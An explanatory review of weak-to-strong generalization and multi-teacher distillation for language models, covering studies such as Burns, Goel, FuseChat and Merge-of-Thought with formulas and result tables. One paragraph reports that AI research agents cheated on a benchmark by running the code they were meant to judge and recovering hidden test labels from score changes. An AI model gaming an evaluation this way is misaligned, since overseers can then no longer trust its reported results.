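The student closed a little under half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. It could learn from the supervisor's labels because the supervisor had been trained on true labels and was more accurate than the student was before fine-tuning.

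To separate the student's own knowledge from what it learned from its supervisor, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that either the supervisor or the strong model trained on true labels answered correctly, but not both. When only the strong model was right, the student answered 71.9% of the questions correctly, and it must have drawn on its own knowledge for these. When only the supervisor was right, the student still answered 42.2% correctly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge it gained from the supervisor.

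Chance may account for some of that 42.2%. The original versions of these tasks have only two possible answers, and two copies of a model fine-tuned on different labels will differ on borderline questions anyway. A better test would compare the student with a second copy trained on true labels, to see how many of the same questions that copy gets right by luck.

There is also evidence from differences between tasks. Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models as

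$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two unrelated models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them. If the models actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also takes account of the models' probabilities.

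Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they accounted for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Complementary knowledge probably helps, but it explains much less of the gain than the first correlation suggests. They also found, across 130 language models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which could leave future models with less to learn from one another.

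### The student's own pretraining sets the ceiling

With a single supervisor, the five standards of comparison are the same, because the average teacher, the best teacher and the ensemble are one model. A student that scores higher must have correctly answered some questions that its teacher got wrong. In weak-to-strong generalization, the student therefore passes the test that is hardest with several teachers, but it does so because it already had most of the knowledge it needed.

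Several results from Burns and colleagues support this explanation. On many language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on true labels. Five examples can show a model what the task is but are too few to teach it much about ethics or science. In chess, models fine-tuned on correct solutions to easy puzzles did no better on the hardest puzzles than they had before.

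Weak labels can also make a strong model's existing knowledge easier to use. Burns and colleagues found that a linear classifier fitted to the strong model's activations with true labels was 72% accurate on a subset of the language tasks. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the same kind of classifier, accuracy rose to 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had changed the model's features so that a linear classifier could more easily extract the right answers, even though many of the weak labels were wrong.

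So in these experiments the student outperformed its teacher but not the same model trained on true labels. Goel and colleagues found a slight exception, in that their students correctly answered some questions that the model trained on true labels had missed, though they still scored 3.8 points lower on average. A developer who wants to improve GPT-4 this way must already have the pretrained GPT-4, and gains only a way to direct its abilities with poor labels. Adding more weak supervisors might bring in more knowledge from outside the model.

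### Automated researchers close most of the gap

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which found ways to bring a student almost to its ceiling. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, which is similar to the reward modelling on which Burns and colleagues had very poor results.

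Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Giving each agent a different starting direction helped a lot. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without one soon settled on similar ideas, though their PGR was still almost three times the human result.

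The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. It first searches the strong model's internal signals, without using labels, for one that consistently separates better replies from worse ones. It gives more weight to training examples on which this signal agrees with the supervisor. After a short round of ordinary training, it adjusts the student to have confident preferences that stay the same when the two replies swap places. It then combines the predictions of 16 students trained this way. Most of these steps draw on the strong model's own knowledge and use the supervisor's labels mainly to direct it.

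The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, see the PGR each time, and keep whichever version happened to do best on the test questions, which inflates their scores. Some also cheated. In a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which amounts to using a verifier instead of the supervisor. They also worked out individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating.

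Tests on new tasks are a better measure of how well the methods work. Wen and colleagues allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves.

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method tested | Not given | 0.75 | Worse than the supervisor |

The second method relied heavily on the strong model's abilities before fine-tuning, and that model was much worse at judging code than mathematics. Even the best method recovered less than half the gap in coding, though still twice as much as the human-tuned methods did.

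Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78, so the result is little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues think they failed to elicit the larger model's knowledge. They had asked it only to choose immediately between two replies, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

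## A strong model trained on several weak supervisors

A second weak supervisor can help a strong model by being right where the first is wrong. With language models, using several supervisors instead of one has raised the student's accuracy by up to about three points. The student usually beats each supervisor, but not always all of them combined. The results depend largely on how much the supervisors' mistakes overlap and whether true labels are available to expose those mistakes.

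### Boosting

In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) studied learning algorithms that answer yes-or-no questions only slightly better than chance. He proved that such an algorithm can be used to build a model of any desired accuracy, provided that it beats chance on every possible mix of examples and that there is a supply of correctly labelled examples.

Running the algorithm many times on the same examples and taking a vote is not enough, because the resulting models may all fail in the same places. Schapire's method trains three models on different examples:

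1. The first model trains on ordinary examples.
2. The second trains on a mix of examples of which the first gets about half right, so it cannot succeed by repeating the first model's answers.
3. The third trains only on examples where the other two disagree.

The three then vote. If each model's error rate on its own examples is at most $a$, the error rate of the vote is at most $3a^2 - 2a^3$, the same as for three models that make mistakes independently. For $a = 0.4$, this bound is about 0.35. Combining three such groups lowers the bound to 0.28, and after five rounds, with up to 243 models, the bound is below 0.03.

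AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire (1999) describe in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, trains the models one after another and gives each example a weight. Let $y_i$ be the true label of example $i$ (1 or −1), $h_t(x_i)$ the answer of model $t$, and $D_t(i)$ the example's current weight. If the examples that the model gets wrong have a total weight of $\epsilon_t$, then

$$\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t}, \qquad D_{t+1}(i) = \frac{D_t(i)\,e^{-\alpha_t y_i h_t(x_i)}}{Z_t}$$

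where $Z_t$ makes the new weights add up to 1. In the final vote, model $t$ has $\alpha_t$ votes.

Suppose ten examples start with a weight of 0.1 each and the first model gets three wrong. The weight of each missed example rises to 0.167, and the others fall to 0.071 each. The three mistakes now make up half the total weight, so the next model has to learn something new to beat chance.

This step needs the true label $y_i$. If we use a weak supervisor's answer instead, AdaBoost gives extra weight to examples where a new model disagrees with the supervisor, even if the new model is right, so later models learn the supervisor's mistakes. Comparing several supervisors helps only partly. When two of them disagree on a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone, and comparing them misses any mistakes they share.

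### Boosted language models

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, adapted AdaBoost to language models by treating each token of an answer as a separate example. Ordinary AdaBoost needs every model to be right more than half the time, which is hard with thousands of possible tokens. They require only that a new model's error $\epsilon_t$ be lower than the error $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ of the pretrained model it started from, and set its votes to

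$$\alpha_t = \ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t} + \ln\frac{\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}{1-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}$$

If the pretrained model gets 80% of tokens wrong and the new model gets 60% wrong, the new model's vote has a weight of 0.98. The ordinary formula would give it a negative weight.

Agrawal and colleagues used up to five Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters as supervisors and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion as the student. They split each set of multiple-choice questions in half. The supervisors trained on true labels for one half and then labelled the other. The student trained on both halves, so some of its labels were true. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

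| Model | Science (ARC) | Qualitative reasoning (QuaRTz) | Mathematics (Math-MC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 54.0 | 81.3 | 61.7 |
| Boosted supervisors combined | 57.0 | 85.2 | 64.0 |
| Strong model, true-labelled half only | 56.0 | 83.5 | 62.9 |
| Student of one supervisor | 56.7 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| Student of the boosted supervisors | 58.7 | 88.1 | 65.0 |
| Strong model trained on true labels | 59.4 | 88.8 | 65.9 |

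Training the student on the boosted group instead of one supervisor improved its score by 2.0 to 3.2 points. This student beat the combined supervisors on all three tests, by 1.0 to 2.9 points. But the student trained on one supervisor did slightly worse than the combined supervisors, although it was more than twice the size of each supervisor.

The true labels in the student's training may explain its lead over the combined supervisors. In another test on QuaRTz, Agrawal and colleagues used Pythia, an older family of models, and trained the students on weak labels alone. The student beat its combined supervisors in only one of the six pairings whose supervisors had at least 410 million parameters. Supervisors with 70 million parameters scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and boosting them improved their students by less than two points. The largest of these students reached only 51%,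 compared with 73% for the same model trained on true labels.

Boosting also needed true labels to set each supervisor's number of votes. With equal votes, five of the 3-billion-parameter supervisors scored 52.8% on science, 76.0% on QuaRTz and 56.3% on mathematics, which was lower than one supervisor scored alone.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ensembles of GPT-2 supervisors that judged whether answers to science questions were correct. AdaBoost barely helped. The combined models scored 68.6%, compared with 68.5% for one model, and the third model in the sequence scored only 52%. Bagging, which trains each model on a different random sample of the labelled data, worked better. Seven bagged medium-sized GPT-2 models scored 71.4% together, up from 69.4% for one, and the largest student improved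 from 73.0% to 73.8%. Bagging 17 of the smallest models raised the supervisors' score from 66.1% to 68.9%, but the largest student stayed at 68.2%, below its combined supervisors.

### Letting the student choose a specialist

When there are no true labels, the student's own guesses can help decide which supervisor to trust. Liu and Alahi tried this with image models in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024). The supervisors used features from AlexNet, and the student used the much better features of DINOv2. One general supervisor covered all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Below it were two specialists with 500 classes each, then four with 250 each, and then eight with 125 each.

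The student first trains on the general supervisor's labels. For each picture, the method then picks the specialist whose prediction is closest to the student's current guess and uses that prediction as the new label. Even if the student recognises a dog but not its breed, the method can still pick the specialist in dogs. The method discards labels that clash with the students' predictions, trains the student on the rest and moves on to the next, narrower group of specialists.

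If the right specialist handled every picture, each doubling of the number of specialists would raise their accuracy by more than five points. When the student chose, the increase was about two-thirds as large. With eight specialists and the filter, PGR was more than 15% higher than with the general supervisor alone. On DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles such as sketches and paintings, six specialists raised PGR by 17% when they gave single answers and by 14% when they gave soft labels.

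Liu and Alahi used true labels to train the supervisors but not the student. The student beat the general supervisor, but it is unclear whether the student also beat the specialists combined, because PGR compares the student with a single supervisor.

### Five supervisors from different families

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used five small language models from different developers, including GPT-2, BLOOM and TinyLlama, as supervisors. These were trained on 5,000 science questions with true labels, then labelled 5,000 others for the student, a Qwen model with 7.7 billion parameters. The supervisors scored between 68.5% and 73.1% at judging whether an answer was correct. The student scored 89.8% when trained on true labels.

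In the simplest version, the student's loss is the average of its losses on the supervisors' labels. In the Bayesian version, the student gives an amount of evidence $\alpha_k$ for each answer $k$, and the answer's probability is its share of the total. Evidence of 9 for "yes" and 1 for "no" gives "yes" a probability of 90%. Evidence of 90 and 10 gives the same probability but expresses more certainty. The loss penalises evidence for any answer that differs from a supervisor's label. When supervisors disagree, every answer differs from at least one label, so the loss discourages the student from becoming too certain.

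The next table gives the student's accuracy with and without Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, which mixes the student's own answers into its training target.

| Supervisors | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best result with one | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Three, averaged | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| Three, Bayesian | 81.9% | 85.0% |
| Five, averaged | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five, Bayesian | 83.1% | 86.6% |

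Without the confidence loss, training on five supervisors was no better than training on the best one alone. With it, the Bayesian method gained 2.3 points, so the student's own knowledge mattered here too. On a second set of questions, about everyday situations, training on three supervisors with the Bayesian method raised the student's score from 73.1% to 76.0%.

The student clearly beat each of the five supervisors and probably beat all five combined, although Cui and colleagues do not report the supervisors' combined score. If the supervisors made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time. But they agreed with one another on about 75% of the questions, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would agree on 59%. Their mistakes therefore overlapped, and a vote would probably have scored below 85%.

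Cui and colleagues also had models extract details such as times and names from spoken requests. The student was now a Llama 2 model, and they measured performance with an F1 score, which gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. The five supervisors scored between 65.1 and 68.0. The best student trained on a single supervisor scored 70.2, and the Bayesian student trained on all five scored 72.1.

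TinyLlama was the second most accurate supervisor on this task, with 67.6, but its student scored only 66.7. BLOOM was the least accurate, with 65.1, yet its student scored 69.0. Repeated runs with BLOOM varied by about two points, so the exact difference is uncertain. When four other supervisors jointly chose one answer for each request, their student scored 71.1, but this fell to 67.1 when TinyLlama joined in proposing and scoring answers.

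### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026) explain in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that an inaccurate supervisor can be a good teacher because a student cannot reproduce every mistake in its labels. They argue that developers should therefore judge a supervisor by the errors that remain after the student has learned from it.

Their theory covers squared error and students that learn linearly, for example by training only a final layer on fixed features. The true answers are $f$, and supervisor $j$ gives the answers $f + e_j$. The student trains on a weighted mix of the supervisors' answers, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, so the error in the mix is $e_w = \sum_j w_j e_j$.

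In the simplest case, the student learns the function closest to its labels among those it can represent. Let $P$ be the operation that keeps the part of a function that the student can represent, and $Q$ the one that keeps the rest. The student learns $Pf + Pe_w$, so its error is $Pe_w - Qf$. These two parts are at right angles, which means that their squares add:

$$R(w) = \|Qf\|^2 + \sum_{j,k} w_j w_k\,\langle Pe_j, Pe_k\rangle$$

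Here $\|Qf\|^2$ is the average squared error the student would have even with true labels, and $\langle Pe_j, Pe_k\rangle$ is the average product of the errors the student inherits from supervisors $j$ and $k$. The best weights for the student minimise the sum. The most accurate mix of labels minimises the same sum with $e_j$ and $e_k$ in place of $Pe_j$ and $Pe_k$, which can give very different weights.

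For example, let $u$ and $v$ be two unrelated error patterns, each with an average square of 1. Suppose the student can represent $u$ and the true answers but not $v$. Supervisor A's error is $u$, and supervisor B's is $-0.5u + 3v$.

| Labels | Error in the labels | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 9.25 | 0.25 |
| Most accurate mix (87% A) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Best mix for the student (33% A) | 4 | 0 |

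In the last mix, the $u$ errors cancel and the student filters out $v$, so it learns perfectly from labels that are much worse than A's.

The same reasoning gives a test for adding another supervisor. Let $\tilde e$ be the error that the student inherits from the best mix so far. With weights that cannot be negative, a new supervisor with inherited error $\tilde e_{\text{new}}$ helps if and only if

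$$\langle \tilde e, \tilde e_{\text{new}}\rangle < \|\tilde e\|^2$$

A supervisor that repeats the inherited errors of the current mix adds nothing. A less accurate one with different errors may help.

But applying the test requires knowing the errors. Li and Cai prove that unlimited unlabelled data cannot always reveal the best weights. They construct two cases in which the true labels differ but the supervisors give the same answers in both cases. The first supervisor should have a weight of 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other, and no method can tell the cases apart without some true labels.

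Fortunately, choosing the weights may not take many. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ true labels, the student's expected error exceeds that of the best mix by at most

$$\frac{v_0^2\,(m-1)}{n}$$

where $v_0^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. For five supervisors and 400 true labels, this is 1% of $v_0^2$, however large the student is. A developer could also train the student on the true labels directly. Li and Cai show that weak supervisors are worth using when true labels are few compared with the complexity of the task and some mix of supervisors captures most of the right answer.

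The tests of the theory used only artificial data. In one constructed group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure. The TinyLlama result is consistent with this, but the theorem does not strictly apply to that result because full fine-tuning of a language model is not linear.

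A supervisor's accuracy can still be a useful guide in practice. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that students often did worse than their supervisors when the data differed from what the supervisors had trained on. The paper's method learns how much weight to give each supervisor while it trains the student, and it favored the more accurate ones. It outperformed other methods by more than 30% on unfamiliar data.

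### Number and variety

Li and Cai's formula also shows why each new supervisor tends to add less. Suppose every supervisor passes on the same squared error $s^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. With $m$ supervisors and equal weights, the inherited error is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, five supervisors reduce the error to 60% of its original size and ten reduce it to 55%, but adding more cannot bring it below 50%. If $\rho$ is 0.1, five reduce it to 28% and ten to 19%.

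Bagged copies of one model probably have strongly correlated errors, which may be why the combined accuracy of Sang and colleagues' supervisors levelled off after about ten. Differences in how varied the supervisors were may also explain why the most accurate group was not the best teacher. A group built from different layers of GPT-2 scored 71.9%, compared with 71.4% for the bagged models, but the largest student scored 73.1% when trained by that group and 73.8% when trained by the bagged models. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

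Cui and colleagues' student improved from 85.0% to 86.6% when they went from three supervisors to five, but the two they added were also the most accurate. Liu and Alahi's supervisors were still improving when there were eight of them, but each doubling halved the number of classes that a specialist had to learn, so the narrower tasks may have helped as much as the additional supervisors.

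## Language models trained on teachers from different developers

Language models from different developers have learned from different text, so together they may teach a student more than near-copies of one model would. But they divide text into different tokens and explain things in different styles, which makes them harder to combine. A few students trained on such teachers have scored higher on average than the best teacher. Many papers, however, report only that a student with several teachers beat a student with one, and both students may be much weaker than the teachers.

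### Matching tokens across vocabularies

Every language model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and gives each one a probability. One model might treat "lighthouse" as a single token, while another splits it into "light" and "house". The second model then makes two predictions where the first makes one, and its probabilities cover a different list. Averaging the two models' predictions requires matching them up first.

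FuseLLM, a method from *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), matches the teacher's tokens to the student's in two steps. It first lines up the two tokenized versions of each text in the way that needs the least editing to turn one into the other. At each position, it then moves the teacher's probabilities to the student's most similarly spelled tokens, as measured by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate two strings. For example, a probability for "gets" would go to "get" if the student had no token for "gets".

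Spelling is a crude guide to meaning, since "cat" is one edit from both "car" and "cats". *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025) describes a later method that also uses the models' scores for the tokens. Still, the matching rule made little difference to FuseLLM, which scored 41.75 on a reasoning test with edit distance and 41.57 with an older rule based on exact matches.

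### FuseLLM

The teachers were Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT, three models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each. The student began as a copy of Llama-2 and trained on another 1.8 billion tokens. For each passage, Wan and colleagues used only the teacher that had best predicted the actual text. The loss weighted the true next tokens at 0.9 and that teacher's probabilities at 0.1. When they used a weighted average of all three teachers' probabilities instead, the student did worse, scoring 41.04 on the reasoning test.

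| Model | Reasoning | Programming | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA | 33.87 | 18.11 | 59.78 |
| MPT | 33.38 | 17.26 | 61.13 |
| Llama-2 | 39.70 | 14.63 | 63.76 |
| Llama-2 trained on the same text, no teachers | 40.44 | 14.83 | 63.86 |
| FuseLLM student | 41.75 | 15.56 | 64.56 |

Averaged over the three columns, the student beat the best single teacher, Llama-2, by 1.3 points. In programming, however, it scored below both OpenLLaMA and MPT. Using the best teacher for each of the 27 tasks in the reasoning test would give 41.83, about the same as the student's score. The student beat all three teachers on 17 of those tasks and scored below the best one on the other ten.

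The extra text accounts for over a third of the student's gain in reasoning, and the teachers probably account for the rest. With only one teacher besides Llama-2, the student scored 41.00 or 41.16, depending on which teacher was added. Wan and colleagues also distilled the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 into the 7-billion-parameter version. That student scored 40.88, so distilling from three small, varied teachers worked better than distilling from one large one. But the large teacher scored 47.92, far above either student.

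### FuseChat and FuseChat-3.0

Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *FuseChat*, applied the idea to six chat models of very different sizes. They matched tokens by counting how often each token in one vocabulary lined up with each token in the other across the training text, rather than by comparing spellings. They paired OpenChat, a 7-billion-parameter model, with each of the other five models instead of combining all the teachers at once, which produced five students of identical design. They then merged the students' weights, giving more influence to those that had changed most and discarding changes that went against the majority.

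The next table gives each model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for the length of its answers, and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench. GPT-4 judged the answers on both tests.

| Model | Parameters | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | 7 billion | 14.90 | 6.84 |
| Starling | 7 billion | 14.70 | 7.01 |
| SOLAR | 10.7 billion | 18.13 | 6.74 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 18.70 | 7.06 |
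| Mixtral | 8 × 7 billion | 23.70 | 7.38 |
| Qwen1.5 | 72 billion | 36.60 | 7.59 |
| OpenChat trained on the same data, no teachers | 7 billion | 14.50 | 6.88 |
| OpenChat trained on all the teachers at once | 7 billion | 13.43 | 6.99 |
| FuseChat | 7 billion | 17.16 | 7.38 |

FuseChat did not surpass its best teacher on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench. It beat only the two teachers of its own size on AlpacaEval, and it tied with Mixtral for second place on MT-Bench. The teachers did help, since the same model did worse without them. But combining all the teachers at once lowered the AlpacaEval score below what the model achieved when trained without teachers.

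Yang, Wan and colleagues stopped matching tokens in *FuseChat-3.0* (2025) and trained the students on the teachers' written answers. The main teachers had 27 to 123 billion parameters and the students 1 to 9 billion. After ordinary fine-tuning on the best answers, they used preference optimization, which trains a student to favour the better of two answers. Both answers in a pair came from the same teacher, so that the student would not just learn to prefer one teacher's style. A reward model, trained to predict human preferences, ranked the chat answers. They checked the mathematics against known solutions and the code with test cases, which gave the students information that did not come from their teachers.

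Yang and colleagues compared each student with its starting point, but *FuseRL* (2025) reports scores from the same judge for three of the four main teachers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 55.5 | 57.5 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 50.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) before training | 28.3 | 28.1 |
| The same model as a FuseChat-3.0 student | 65.4 | 58.2 |

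The student beat all three teachers on AlpacaEval by about ten points or more, but on Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, it beat only Gemma 2. Part of its success may come from style, which also made early imitations of proprietary chatbots look better than they were. On tests with checkable answers, the student improved much less, gaining 6.3 points in mathematics and 1.6 in general knowledge, and losing 0.3 in coding.

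### When more teachers make a student worse

Reasoning models write long solutions before answering, and developers can easily pool solutions from several of them. In *Merge-of-Thought Distillation*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether pooling helps. Four teachers solved the same 200 mathematics problems, and the students trained only on solutions that reached the correct answer. All the students and two of the teachers were Qwen3 models. The third teacher, QwQ, came from the same developer, and the fourth, DeepSeek-R1, came from another. The table gives average scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions for one of the two problem sets.

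| Training data | 8-billion student | 14-billion student | 30-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.5 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| QwQ | 71.9 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.6 | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.3 | 77.0 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 73.7 |
| All four pooled | 72.5 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| Merge-of-Thought | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 |

Pooling the four teachers' solutions worked better than using any single teacher for the smallest student, but for the largest, three of the teachers each worked better alone. DeepSeek-R1's solutions lowered every student's score, even though the solutions were all correct and R1 itself scored 74.9. On-policy distillation can fail even more badly when the teacher comes from a different developer.

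Since the answers were right, the problem must be in how the teachers reached or explained them. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes recognisable "reasoning signatures" in teachers' solutions and warns that mismatched signatures can disrupt learning. The blog post *Knowledge distillation* adds that a student trained on both a concise teacher and a wordy one may learn an average style that matches neither.

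Suppose two teachers solve a problem by different ten-step methods, and a student learns both equally well. If the student can tell from its earlier steps which method it is following, it will continue with that method. If it can't, and takes each step from either method with equal probability, only $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2%, of its solutions will follow one method throughout. The rest will be mixtures that neither teacher would write.

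Shen and colleagues found that larger students cope worse with mixed teachers than smaller students do. They suggest that a larger student already closely resembles some of its teachers, so the other teachers' solutions act as noise. Averaging of styles is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, larger students should cope better, because they can keep the teachers' methods apart.

### Merging the students instead of the data

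Merge-of-Thought keeps the teachers' solutions apart during training. In each round, Shen and colleagues made four copies of the student, trained each on one teacher's solutions for 50 steps, and averaged their weights:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\theta^{(t,k)}$$

Here $\theta^{(t,k)}$ is the weights of the copy that trained on teacher $k$ in round $t$. Averaging preserves a change in full if all four copies share it, but shrinks it to a quarter if it occurs in only one. After five rounds, the merged student beat the best single-teacher student by one to three points at every student size and on both sets of problems. DeepSeek-R1 now seemed to help slightly, since leaving it out lowered the scores by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

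The merged students with 14 and 30 billion parameters also scored higher than two of their teachers, Qwen3-32B (76.8) and DeepSeek-R1. But Shen and colleagues give no score for Qwen3-235B, which is over seven times the size of Qwen3-32B, so the students may not have outscored the best teacher. A two-point difference on these competitions is only about one question in 60, although averaging over 16 attempts makes the scores steadier.

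Some of the gain may come from the merging itself. The four copies trained for a total of 1,000 steps, while each of the other students trained for 250. The merged student also reached a flatter minimum, which Pham and colleagues found can help even without a teacher.

### Choosing or combining the teachers' answers

A simpler remedy is to give the student only one explanation per question. Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, found that a student's accuracy fell as they added more teachers. They then used multiple-choice tests to compare ways of choosing among four teachers' explanations. Every student also trained on the true answers, and the largest student had 783 million parameters.

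| Model | OpenBookQA | ARC | RiddleSense | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single teacher (Llama 3.1, 8 billion) | 65.6 | 71.7 | 61.0 | 75.0 | 68.3 |
| Student, no teachers | 72.0 | 60.3 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 63.2 |
| Student, all explanations | 68.8 | 59.8 | 67.3 | 54.3 | 62.5 |
| Student, one chosen explanation | 75.2 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 67.6 |

Here, the student trained with all four teachers together did slightly worse than the student trained with none. Choosing one explanation per question raised the average score by five points, but the student still scored just below the best teacher. It beat every teacher on OpenBookQA and RiddleSense, but so did the student with no teachers, so those results are due in large part to training on the true answers.

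The best explanation for a student may not come from the strongest teacher. In *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored each teacher's response for quality and for how probable the student already found its words, since very improbable text is hard to learn from. They then trained a router to predict which teacher would score best on each question. The router sent over 95% of questions to smaller teachers. A student with 3 billion parameters averaged 58.1 across six tests when the router chose its teachers, and 55.4 when it learned from either the strongest teacher alone or a mix of strong and weak ones. These comparisons are between students, so they do not show that any student surpassed its teachers.

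Developers can also combine the teachers before training, so that the student has a single target. *Multi-Teacher Distillation*, a workshop talk, recommends this "ensemble-then-distill" approach because the usual loss tends to spread a student's probability across the teachers' different answers. But when Jin and colleagues had another language model merge the four explanations into one, their largest student averaged 63.3, almost the same as with no teachers.

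Newer methods combine the teachers' solutions step by step. In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026), the teachers build a single solution together. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) instead joins steps from finished solutions, such as one teacher's set-up and another's derivation. This could correctly solve a problem that neither teacher solved alone, which choosing between complete solutions cannot do.

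### Weighting teachers by reliability

Weighting keeps all the teachers but gives the better ones more influence. In *FuseRL*, a reward model scores each teacher's best answer to a question, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. After fine-tuning alone, the student did worse with several weighted answers than with only the best one, scoring 38.8 against 41.5 on AlpacaEval. After preference optimization, it did better with the weighted answers, scoring 70.1 against 67.1. The score of 70.1 was higher than that of all four teachers, the best of which scored 55.5. But on Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, the student scored 43.7, below every teacher.

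Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, set the weights separately for each token. Their student, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, learned to summarise Bangla news from Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. A teacher got more weight when it concentrated its probability on fewer tokens. A second calculation measured the teachers' agreement $A$, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical predictions, and set the share of the loss that came from them:

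$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5(A-0.5)}}$$

The teachers supplied 92% of the loss when their predictions were identical and 8% when their predictions did not overlap. The rest came from the human-written summary. The table gives ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a generated summary matches a human one in wording and word order.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter student | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no teachers | 0.216 |
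| One teacher (32 billion) | 0.211 |
| One teacher (14 billion) | 0.211 |
| Both, fixed weights | 0.210 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.117 |
| Both, weighted by confidence and agreement | 0.177 |

None of the distilled students beat ordinary fine-tuning. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the student was already close to its teachers' level, but they do not report the teachers' scores in this experiment. The agreement rule may also lose much of the benefit of a second teacher, because it gives the teachers the most weight when they agree, which is when one teacher would be enough.

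Another of their experiments suggests that adding dissimilar teachers can remove most of the benefit of a good one. A small Bangla model scored 0.231 without a teacher and 0.288 when taught by a larger model of the same family, which itself scored 0.300. When they added summaries from two multilingual models with a different vocabulary, the score fell to 0.241. The teachers had not helped the Qwen student, but ordinary fine-tuning on 141,000 documents instead of 20,000 raised its score from 0.216 to 0.234.

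## Specialist copies of one language model merged back into it

A developer can avoid the mismatched vocabularies and styles of outside teachers by using copies of the student as teachers. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), each copy trains as a specialist in one subject, and the original model then learns from all of them. Several developers finished training large models this way in 2026. The student usually acquires most of what the specialists learned. It sometimes scores slightly higher than a specialist in that specialist's subject, but most of these margins are small enough to be due to chance. The specialists gain the new skills through reinforcement learning, and distillation combines those skills in one model.

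### Three stages of training

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the method in three stages:

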